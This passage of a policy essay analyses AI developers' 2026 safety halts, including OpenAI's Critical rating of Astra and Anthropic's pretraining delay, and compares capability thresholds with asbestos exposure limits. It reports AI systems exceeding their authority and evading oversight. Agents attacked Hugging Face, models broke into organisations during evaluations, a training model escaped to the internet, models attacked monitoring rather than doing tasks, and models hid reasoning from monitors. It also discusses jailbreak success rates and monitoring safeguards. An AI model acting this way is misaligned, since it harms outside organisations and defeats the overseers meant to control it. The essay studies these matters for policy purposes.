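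On 7 August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyberattack ability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Astra had taken no part in the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as its Preparedness Framework required. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

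OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra. It paused the internal activities that did not yet meet its stricter security controls:

- Staff had to run Astra in isolated environments with restricted access to networks and tools.
- OpenAI strengthened the protection and encryption of the model's weights.
- Monitors had to cover every use of Astra as an agent, including training and testing, and to alert a security team that could interrupt it.

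On 18 August, some training and testing met these requirements, but a "significant number" of workloads were still waiting. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. It was also holding its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards in smaller runs and looked for more evidence of alignment.

The framework's strict halt at Critical ends once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI announced its stricter controls less than a day after its finding, so any such halt may have lasted only hours, or may not have happened at all if the controls were already written. Astra's delay came from a separate requirement that safeguards be adequate during development, which held up some workloads for weeks. OpenAI applied this requirement before it was sure that Astra had reached the threshold.

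The evidence became stronger during August. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions led by experts, it also found ways through the defences of a well-protected browser and operating system. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical.

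The developer explained in the same announcement that it would release Astra anyway because it believed its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is the framework's condition for release. The safeguards addressed the risks that people would use Astra for attacks and that Astra would attack something without permission.

Against misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably. On a set of requests designed to get round its refusals, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. So 8.5% got through instead of 41%, nearly five times fewer. But an attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one in ten would succeed is:

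1 − 0.915¹⁰ = 59%

This exaggerates the danger, because repeated attempts tend to fail for the same reason, and OpenAI also screens requests with separate classifiers and investigates suspicious accounts. But it still explains why the company could not rely on refusals alone. OpenAI also set tighter limits on accounts it considered risky, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber features.

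OpenAI added monitors that read the model's reasoning and stop activity that looks unauthorised. It also tested Astra in a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model given very hard tasks could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra may still do it rarely. If OpenAI had run 100 such tests, seeing no attempts would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

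OpenAI also had a commercial reason to release Astra. According to Fortune (2026), the company regarded sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical revenue stream. OpenAI argues that such models should help defenders find flaws before attackers do, which may well be true and also suits its business. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the Critical rating raised new questions about how to release models that can discover and exploit unknown flaws.

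On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra, before it had formally settled how dangerous Astra was. It rated Astra Critical four days later, and two days after that it began releasing the model to selected customers. However, it had already been treating Astra as possibly Critical for three weeks, so the formal rating required little that it wasn't already doing. It was also still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

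OpenAI said in August that government agencies and AI safety organisations would test Astra, but its account of the decision relies on its own judgement that the safeguards were good enough.

### September's escape and the shelved successor

The new controls did not prevent another escape, though monitoring detected it. In September, during training, a model exploited a configuration error to reach the live internet. Business Today reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is stronger evidence that the monitoring works than the replay was, since nobody had designed the system around this incident.

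The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), reported that OpenAI stopped the affected run. OpenAI also said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, but did not set an end date. By November it was training frontier models again.

On 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of the model, because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A month earlier, OpenAI had called the first Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it did stay within that scope. The improvement did not carry over to the next version, so a developer cannot assume that a successor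 will behave as well as the model it replaces.

The framework may have required this halt. OpenAI had already said that a model with Astra's hacking ability needs strong protection against unauthorised actions, and GPT-6.1 Astra probably had at least that ability. But the model's behaviour in tests raised the alarm, rather than a finding that it was too capable.

### Anthropic's summer halts and November measures

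Anthropic first halted work after discovering that Claude had broken into three organisations during evaluations. In a post of 31 August, it wrote that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also built a system to block attempts to escape a test environment, and had cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Anthropic had begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, before any of the incidents became public.

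In November Amodei described four more measures and attributed none of them to an incident. They affect different stages of work, although some news reports did not distinguish between them.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes this passage and another in which Amodei says the company had delayed full internal use of a frontier model. Staff could use it only in limited ways while Anthropic continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

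Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with the progress by January. On 3 December, Rojas reported that the delay was still in force and that Anthropic's existing models were unaffected.

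The last measure is a 14-day wait after Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier", before it uses that model in research to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the wait as an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on AI systems that improve their own successors. Safety research is exempt and can start as soon as Anthropic approves the model for internal use (Business Today, *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*). Amodei proposes a longer wait for the whole industry, perhaps 60 to 90 days, after significantly more powerful models.

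Anthropic's policy did not require the six-week delay, since it requires delay only when the company has a clear lead or its competitors are all demonstrably careful. Amodei justified the length of the delay by saying that American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", which does not suggest a clear lead. He set a new standard, found that the company did not meet it, and waited. Anthropic's earlier policy had promised something similar, though tied to defined capability levels, but the company dropped that promise in February.

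The pause in releases is more closely linked to the policy. Anthropic promises to maintain filters on dangerous requests for models that reach its lower weapons threshold. Releasing a model with filters too weak for it might have broken that promise, although Amodei did not give this as his reason for the pause.

Some people doubted that the training delay was real. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one generation of models and moved its computers to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Others replied that a chief executive who faked such a public promise would risk exposure by a whistleblower and lose trust for a small gain, and they pointed to the staff Anthropic had moved to safety work. These replies are reasonable, but only someone with access to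 Anthropic's computing schedule could settle the question.

Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that a delay would be enough. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources, reported that employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only and whether to go on training new ones at all. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Daily Sabah summarises the findings in *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

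One concern was that advanced models increasingly conceal their reasoning and sometimes give explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. If that is right, it weakens monitors like those OpenAI added for Astra, which rely partly on reading a model's reasoning. An Anthropic spokesperson said keeping a model internal does not make it safe and the company may hold back releases even when this is costly. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

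### What caused each halt

The table lists threshold findings as well as halts. It is probably incomplete, since a developer can delay a model without telling anyone. "Choice" means the company gave no threshold or incident as its reason. The last column is an interpretation of the frameworks' wording.

| Date and developer | Cause | What stopped | How long, and what ended it | Did the framework require a halt? |
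|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, Anthropic | Threshold: weapons level not ruled out for Claude Opus 4 | Nothing | Not applicable | No, only safeguards |
| June 2025, OpenAI | Threshold: models approaching High in biology | Nothing announced | Not applicable | No, only safeguards |
| February 2026, OpenAI | Threshold: first model treated as High in cyberattacks | Nothing announced | Not applicable | No, only safeguards |
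| June 2026, Anthropic | Threshold: CB-2 judged not reached | Nothing | Not applicable | No |
| July 2026, OpenAI | Incident: Hugging Face | Frontier models running code or using online tools on research clusters | Partly lifted soon, then workload by workload as controls improved | Apparently not |
| July to August 2026, OpenAI | Incident: Hugging Face, with Astra's early results as a further concern | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, until OpenAI had tightened security and monitoring | Apparently not |
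| August 2026, OpenAI | Incident and threshold together | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August, when new requirements were in place | Partly |
| 7 August 2026, OpenAI | Threshold: Critical not ruled out for Astra | Astra work that fell short of stricter controls | Up to several weeks, until each workload complied | Yes |
| Summer 2026, Anthropic | Incident: break-ins during evaluations | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | No |
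| September 2026, OpenAI | Incident: a model in training reached the internet | Training, testing and tool use for the most capable models | No end date given; training had resumed by November | Apparently not |
| 28 September 2026, OpenAI | Alignment test: model exceeded its authorised scope | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end announced | Possibly |
| Autumn 2026, Anthropic | Choice: more testing and monitoring wanted | Full internal use of a frontier model | Length not given | No |
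| Autumn 2026, Anthropic | Choice: misuse filters below the company's standard | General release of new frontier models | Until the filters improve | Possibly |
| November 2026, Anthropic | Choice: higher security and alignment standard | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, to January | No |
| November 2026, Anthropic | Choice: slower self-improvement | Use of new frontier models to improve their successors | 14 days for each model | No |

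Of the eleven halts, four followed incidents, four were the company's choice, one followed an alignment test and one followed a threshold. The eleventh was the hold on OpenAI's largest run. OpenAI named both the Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible Critical rating as reasons for slowing down, and it did not separate their effects.

These numbers somewhat understate the effect of the thresholds. OpenAI would probably have delayed some work on Astra even if no agent had escaped, because its framework required safeguards during development once a model reached Critical. After one model reaches Critical, OpenAI has to meet the same standard for comparable models, so Astra's rating may also have contributed to the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra.

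But the incidents also contributed to the halt on Astra. In the weeks before 7 August, OpenAI built better isolation and monitoring because of the Hugging Face attack, and it wrote that it had applied the lessons to Astra. Without that attack, the same threshold might have triggered weaker safeguards. The incidents also stopped work on models below Critical, which no threshold did.

Amodei wants thresholds to have a larger role than they have had so far. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes his proposal for "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety also improves. Anthropic's training delay and its pause in releases did not depend on such a rule.

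### What the halts cost

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but did not give a sum. The clearest figure is the roughly 20% extra computing power for monitoring, which OpenAI will keep using after the halts end. OpenAI also gave up some early cyber-defence revenue by restricting Astra's advanced features, and it expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work.

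Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, describes how Anthropic was using the extra time. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also planned to replace outside software with its own.

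Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, so the delay could matter in a race as close as the one Amodei describes. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, which reduces the loss. But the evaluation organisation METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a complete six-week stop would lose about as much progress as a twelve-week stop would have the year before.

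Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45 on 30 November, the day Amodei announced it and less than two weeks after the company's stock market listing. Scripps News put the company's value at around $1.3 trillion, so the rise was worth about $200 billion, more than twice the $81 billion Anthropic had raised by going public.

The share price may have risen for other reasons. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports weekend rumours that Anthropic had used AI to find ways to defeat encryption. The company did not confirm them, and some experts thought them overblown. The share price had also been volatile, with a first-day valuation of $2 trillion. One day's trading can't show that investors reward caution, but it suggests that a limited delay, with existing products still on sale, need not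 frighten them.

### How the halts compare with the asbestos record

The training halts have no clear counterpart in the history of asbestos. No asbestos producer seems to have suspended mining for a few weeks because its customers' dust controls were not ready. OpenAI's hold on its largest run and Anthropic's delay of pretraining both slowed work on more powerful models. The 14-day wait has even less of a parallel, since no asbestos product could help a company make a more dangerous one.

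AI developers' halts after incidents differ from the asbestos record mainly in speed. OpenAI could trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents within about a week and stop the relevant work at once, whereas cancers caused by asbestos dust took decades to appear. The nearest parallel is the British government's response to the 1982 documentary about Alice Jefferson. Officials had left a report unused for nearly three years until the film showed them a victim. The government then lowered the limits, but the factories kept running.

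Three of the AI measures resemble the British industry's withdrawal of blue asbestos: the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic's pause in general releases, and the restricted access to Astra's cyber features. In each case the producer kept its most dangerous product, or the most dangerous part of it, from most buyers before the law required it, and went on selling the rest. GPT-6 Astra stayed on the market after OpenAI shelved its successor, as white asbestos did after companies withdrew blue.

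The restricted access to Astra is the closest match to the asbestos trade in that sales to some customers continued. South African mines went on selling blue asbestos abroad after British firms stopped buying it, and OpenAI kept some customers for Astra's advanced cyber features. However, OpenAI chose those customers for defensive work and could monitor what they did. Asbestos mines could not monitor their customers once they had shipped the fibre.

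The strict British limit on blue asbestos made it uneconomic to use, which helped to remove it from the market. The controls on Astra were also expensive, but OpenAI could still afford to release it four weeks after its first warning.

Developers may also eventually release the shelved model and resume the paused releases, because they can retrain a model or improve its filters. Asbestos companies had no way to make blue asbestos safer, so the British industry did not return to it after giving it up.

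## Do thresholds make continued AI scaling acceptable, as exposure limits did for asbestos?

The licensing charge, that a producer's limit mainly makes continued expansion acceptable, combines three claims:

- The producer sets the limit where it can afford to meet it.
- The limit shifts the burden of proof to the people who want production to stop.
- The limit takes the place of a stronger rule, such as a ban or a cap on output.

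Any of these claims can be true without the others. An industry might comply with a limit at little cost and still lose the argument over a ban a few years later. Critics have been making all three claims about AI since the autumn of 2023, when Anthropic had just published its first Responsible Scaling Policy and the British government was preparing an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

### The dispute of 2023

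A campaign group called Control AI formed that October, largely to stop the summit from endorsing scaling policies. Miotti (2023) made the group's case in *Taking control*. He argued that such a policy lets a company decide for itself how much risk is worth taking, that nobody enforces the company's promises, and that the company may break them if it thinks a rival is behaving dangerously. Anthropic had also admitted that it did not yet know which safeguards its most advanced future models would need. Miotti quoted the physicist Max Tegmark, who thought "responsible scaling" sounded like the work of the lobbyists behind "clean coal". Miotti wanted governments to ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, roughly the amount used to train ChatGPT, outside a single international project. Developers of somewhat smaller models would have to prove that their models were safe.

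Other critics compared the policies with ordinary risk management. Designers of American nuclear reactors start from a tolerable level of harm, such as core damage no more than once in 10,000 years, and improve the design until the estimate falls below it. A scaling policy instead starts from what a model can do. If the developer then calls a disaster "unlikely", readers can't tell whether that means one chance in ten or one in a thousand. The critics also disliked the name "responsible scaling" because it assumes, before anyone has run a test, that scaling will continue. They suggested that companies call the documents voluntary safety commitments, admit that nobody could show they were sufficient, and point readers to measures that would be enough.

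Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, defended scaling policies in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it. A scaling policy puts that condition in writing by committing the company to stop when tests find a certain ability and resume when it has met certain safety targets. He thought companies would accept this more readily than an immediate pause, because they give up possible future profits more easily than present ones. Once most companies had signed up, governments could compel the reckless minority to do the same. He expected the hardest condition to meet would be understanding a model well enough to rule out deception.

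*Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, by another advocate, was more cautious, arguing that early policies already reduced risk by making protective work urgent but were no substitute for regulation.

Karnofsky (2024), who helped devise the first scaling policies and later worked on Anthropic's, summarized the idea as a rule that if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay if it needs to. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the purpose as preparing for the dangers "without unnecessarily slowing the development of new technology". Both a defender of controlled use and someone who wanted a real stop rule could have accepted that wording, because it doesn't specify who decides which delays are unnecessary.

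Miotti's criticism and Hubinger's plan have each held up only in part. Miotti complained that companies did not have to specify what they would do about a dangerous model, but the current frameworks do list safeguards, and OpenAI's includes a rule to halt. Hubinger's first step happened, in that twelve companies had frameworks by 2025, though SaferAI gave them a median score of 18%. His later steps mostly have not happened. In early 2025, a reader commented under his post that purely voluntary policies are not "pauses done right", though policies backed by international regulation might be. Hubinger correctly replied that government regulation had been part of his plan from the start.

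### Limits that producers can afford

The asbestos record mostly supports the claim that producers set limits they can afford. Greenberg found that every standard Britain accepted was practical for production, and OSHA said openly that it chose its 1986 limit based on feasibility.

Anthropic reached a similar position from the opposite direction. Its early policy was based on what protection would keep the danger low at each level of ability, whether or not the company could provide it. Anthropic could provide it at the lower weapons threshold, and put its ASL-3 protections in place. At the higher levels, it would have had to protect its models from state-backed thieves. The Anthropic adviser who led the work on version 3.0 of the policy saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing, perhaps for years, since models might reach those levels within about two years. The company dropped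 its general promise to stop, and now also publishes a roadmap of safety goals chosen to be ambitious but achievable.

The claim now fits Anthropic fairly well. The British asbestos committees started from what factories could manage and tightened the limit as evidence came in, whereas Anthropic started from what it thought safety required and dropped the parts it couldn't meet alone. In its favour, Anthropic still publishes the stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which is close to what the risk-management critics had asked for. No asbestos company seems to have published precautions that it thought necessary but would not take.

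Anthropic could also absorb its recent halts. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, points out that the company released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The pretraining delay affected a future model, and the company had already told investors in October, in a section on business risks, that it was delaying pretraining by "more than a month". However, Amodei has said that holding back the Mythos model from February to June probably lost Anthropic a significant part of a several-month lead. If he is right, the company has accepted at least one delay that weakened its position.

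It is harder to say how much risk an affordable limit leaves. Koessler and colleagues noted in 2024 that it was unclear whether the developers' capability thresholds kept risk to an acceptable level. *Responsible Scaling*, from the research organisation the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares Anthropic's original policy with the risks that other industries tolerate. It puts the highest probability that society should accept for an event that kills 1,000 or more people at between one in 10,000 and one in 10 billion per year, and suggests that Anthropic's thresholds probably allowed more risk than that.

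Experience cannot yet settle the question. Suppose the true risk of such an event from these models were 1% a year, a hundred times the loosest of those tolerances. Eighteen months passed between the first model under ASL-3, in May 2025, and November 2026. The chance of getting through them without a disaster would be:

0.99^1.5 = 98.5%

Asbestos factories looked safe in their early decades because the disease was slow to appear. AI models could look safe because rare disasters usually don't happen in any given year, so a clean record would be almost certain even if the risk were a hundred times too high.

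### Who has to prove what

Miotti wrote that scaling policies presume a model is safe until somebody proves otherwise, the reverse of normal practice in high-risk industries. This is only partly true of how companies have used the frameworks, because who bears the burden of proof depends on the decision. The table gives an interpretation of five examples.

| Decision | What happens while the evidence is unclear | Who needs evidence to change that |
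|---|---|---|
| The EPA's first attempt at an asbestos ban, which a court overturned in 1991 | Sales continue | The regulator |
| Anthropic's weapons safeguards, May 2025 | The safeguards apply | The developer |
| OpenAI's stricter controls on Astra, August 2026 | The controls apply | The developer |
| Anthropic's duty to delay when it has a clear lead | Work continues | Anyone who wants the delay |
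| Amodei's promise to stop if AI cannot be built safely | Work continues | Anyone who wants the stop |

So when the evidence is uncertain, the developer is expected to add safeguards but does not have to stop. Asbestos companies got the benefit of the doubt more often. In the 1960s, Turner & Newall treated the weak evidence from its own follow-up study as a reason to carry on as before.

Doubt about whether a model is dangerous can last a long time. Nine months after Anthropic switched on its weapons safeguards, and after a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high or that it was low. Scaling policies had assumed a sharper division between clearly safe and clearly dangerous models. The adviser behind version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy expects the grey area to be wide, and thinks that a company that stopped scaling within it would look alarmist and change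 nothing. A critic could accept all of this and conclude that developers should bear the burden of proof, because otherwise nobody will ever have enough evidence to stop them.

Amodei writes that if Anthropic came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". He doesn't say what evidence would persuade the company. A Turner & Newall director could have made the same promise in 1955 without having to close a factory, because the company could cite Doll's suggestion that earlier working conditions had caused the cancers.

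A strict stop rule can also distort the judgement that triggers it. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, the company would have had to slow down alone if it found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. The adviser felt enormous pressure to conclude that models fell short. He did not think his colleagues had made any unreasonable decisions, and he has an obvious interest in defending the rewrite, but his account is plausible and resembles the managers' arguments with Peto over the dust at Rochdale. Dropping the stop rule relieves this pressure, but the company could also keep the rule and relieve the pressure by having somebody outside make the judgement.

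*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* offers another test of where the burden lies by asking what would have seemed a good reason to pause in 2020. Its examples are a model that appears to deceive its developers and one that breaks out of containment in a toy experiment. Models have since done such things, so it argues that developers should act as if they had promised to stop. The weakness is that nobody made the promise, and it is easy to pick the warning signs afterwards. Still, the essay describes a real risk, because people get used to each warning sign as it arrives. In 2026 models escaped containment outside toy experiments, and developers resumed most of the work within weeks, with better monitoring.

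### Limits in place of stronger rules

Asbestos producers and their allies openly offered exposure limits as an alternative to a ban. Canada made that argument at the World Trade Organization, and in 2006 the ILO's conference had to say that its asbestos convention was not an endorsement of continued use.

Control AI expected scaling policies to make continued AI scaling acceptable in the same way at the Bletchley summit. In *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, the group claims success because the summit's communiqué did not endorse the policies and the British prime minister avoided the term even when asked about it directly. This is the group's own assessment of its influence. Even without an endorsement of scaling policies, its stronger proposals, the cap on computing power and the international project, did not become law.

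Governments have partly done what Hubinger predicted. California's law and the European code of practice build on the companies' own frameworks, but neither comes close to requiring a pause at a given capability. According to the adviser, who has followed the policy debates, lawmakers care a great deal about whether a safety practice is feasible without slowing the industry, and they find it much easier to require what companies already do. This is a good argument for getting companies to adopt better practices early, but it also means the law tends to settle at the level the industry has chosen, as it did in Britain for most of the century of asbestos use.

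Amodei's requests in November 2026 go well beyond that. He proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a waiting period before new models help to build their successors, and a government power to block training, internal use or release. He also wants a federal law that leaves states mostly free to go further and doesn't protect companies that comply from lawsuits. The exposure to lawsuits matters because they did more than limits to bring down Johns-Manville. Asbestos manufacturers accepted regulation in 1931 and helped to write it, so asking for rules doesn't by itself show good faith. But they don't seem ever to have asked for inspectors who could stop a mine from opening.

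Even so, an ambitious proposal can compete with a stronger one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports most of Amodei's proposals on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, but disagrees about thresholds. He would cap the computing power that companies use for AI research rather than block models at certain capabilities, as Amodei proposes. He also wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China, because he thinks developers need many years to learn how to control superintelligent AI.

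Amodei rejects a pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he thinks the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. The first reason would not apply to a pause that every country joined, but he does not say whether he would support one. If he would not, his objection rests on the benefits and his confidence in safety, which were also the asbestos industry's grounds.

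### Differences between the two industries

AI developers have warned the public about their product without a court order forcing them to disclose their fears. In 2023, the heads of three leading companies signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and Amodei estimated the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at around 10 to 25%. Turner & Newall, by contrast, was still reassuring a worried customer in 1968.

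Many people are sceptical of these warnings, and Tech Trenches treats them as a sales technique in use since 2019. The warnings probably help sell the product, since a dangerous model is also a powerful one. But that does not make them false, and they have given critics more to use against the companies than asbestos campaigners had for most of the century. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters in November, on the day its shares began trading, and they could quote the company's own chief executive.

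AI developers also publish test results, including unflattering ones, in documents that run to hundreds of pages. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's concession in his September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The sponsors of the Saranac experiments made that kind of choice when they had the tumours in mice left out of the 1951 paper. There is no evidence that an AI company has done anything comparable, but readers of its reports would have trouble finding out if it had, which is the main reason for putting evaluators inside the companies.

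A bad AI threshold may also be harder to correct than a bad asbestos limit, so AI developers have more reason to worry than asbestos producers did. Asbestos killed people one at a time over decades, so regulators could count the deaths and correct a bad limit, and even a late ban saved lives. A single AI failure on the scale the developers describe might leave nobody able to lower the limit afterwards. This is a reason to set a wide safety margin in advance, as Stokinger wanted for carcinogens in the 1950s, but Anthropic dropped its own fixed margin in 2024.

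AI companies also have an argument for continuing to scale that no asbestos company could have made. Asbestos never helped to clean up asbestos, but Amodei thinks AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious AI. He also thinks a careful company at the front lowers the total risk by raising everyone else's standards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish frameworks within a year of Anthropic's, and OpenAI followed Anthropic in letting in embedded evaluators. However, Amodei grants that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The leading company then pulls its rivals towards both better safety practice and more dangerous models, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

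### What would have happened without the limits

If Britain had not adopted its weak asbestos regulations in 1931, it would probably have had none. Almost nobody was calling for a ban, and even the unions' medical adviser, Thomas Legge, saw no suitable substitute for asbestos. Without the regulations, British workers would probably have breathed more dust for longer.

By the mid-1970s a ban had become a realistic alternative. Producers responded to calls for a ban by proposing controlled use instead, so the doctrine probably delayed bans in some countries. The length of the delay is conjecture. The Dutch estimate gives the cost of waiting until 1993 to ban asbestos, but it does not separate the effect of exposure limits from the effects of jobs, cheap fibre and lobbying.

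Sweden had strict workplace protection but gave up on control and banned asbestos early, while India and Thailand, where limits were weak or unenforced, did not. This suggests that limits by themselves did not keep asbestos legal. A serious attempt to enforce a limit may hasten a ban because regulators see where control fails, while a limit that exists mainly on paper helps the industry more. The comparison is suggestive at best, since rich countries also had better substitutes and stronger unions.

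The evidence for AI is even thinner. Developers were already training larger models quickly before any of them had a framework, and the 2023 call for a six-month pause did not lead to a pause. Development would therefore probably not be much slower today without scaling policies. Critics can reply that the policies reassured governments when they were most willing to act, but nobody can show what those governments would otherwise have done.

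The evidence that frameworks have made AI safer comes mainly from insiders. The adviser credits Anthropic's policy with making its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, because this needed work from many departments with other priorities. OpenAI's framework delayed some work on Astra. But the adviser worries that Anthropic's focus on protecting model weights took effort away from ordinary security, and the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests that the frameworks barely addressed. On balance, the frameworks probably improved safeguards against the specific dangers they named.

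They have had little effect on speed. In the AI Futures Project's model, even measures that go beyond the frameworks would slow AI only slightly. The table gives Lifland's median estimates, which are very uncertain.

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, kept up while AI speeds up its own development | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
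| A 60 to 90-day wait for every frontier developer | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In the model, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. His group wants a much longer slowdown, so it has some reason to stress how little these steps achieve, though it also praises the waiting period as a good first step.

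Amodei's change of mind is further evidence. He dismissed the 2023 pause letter as premature and now wants the industry to slow down. According to Ball, the two reasons he gives are that AI systems have begun to improve their successors and that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, neither of which is a threshold finding.
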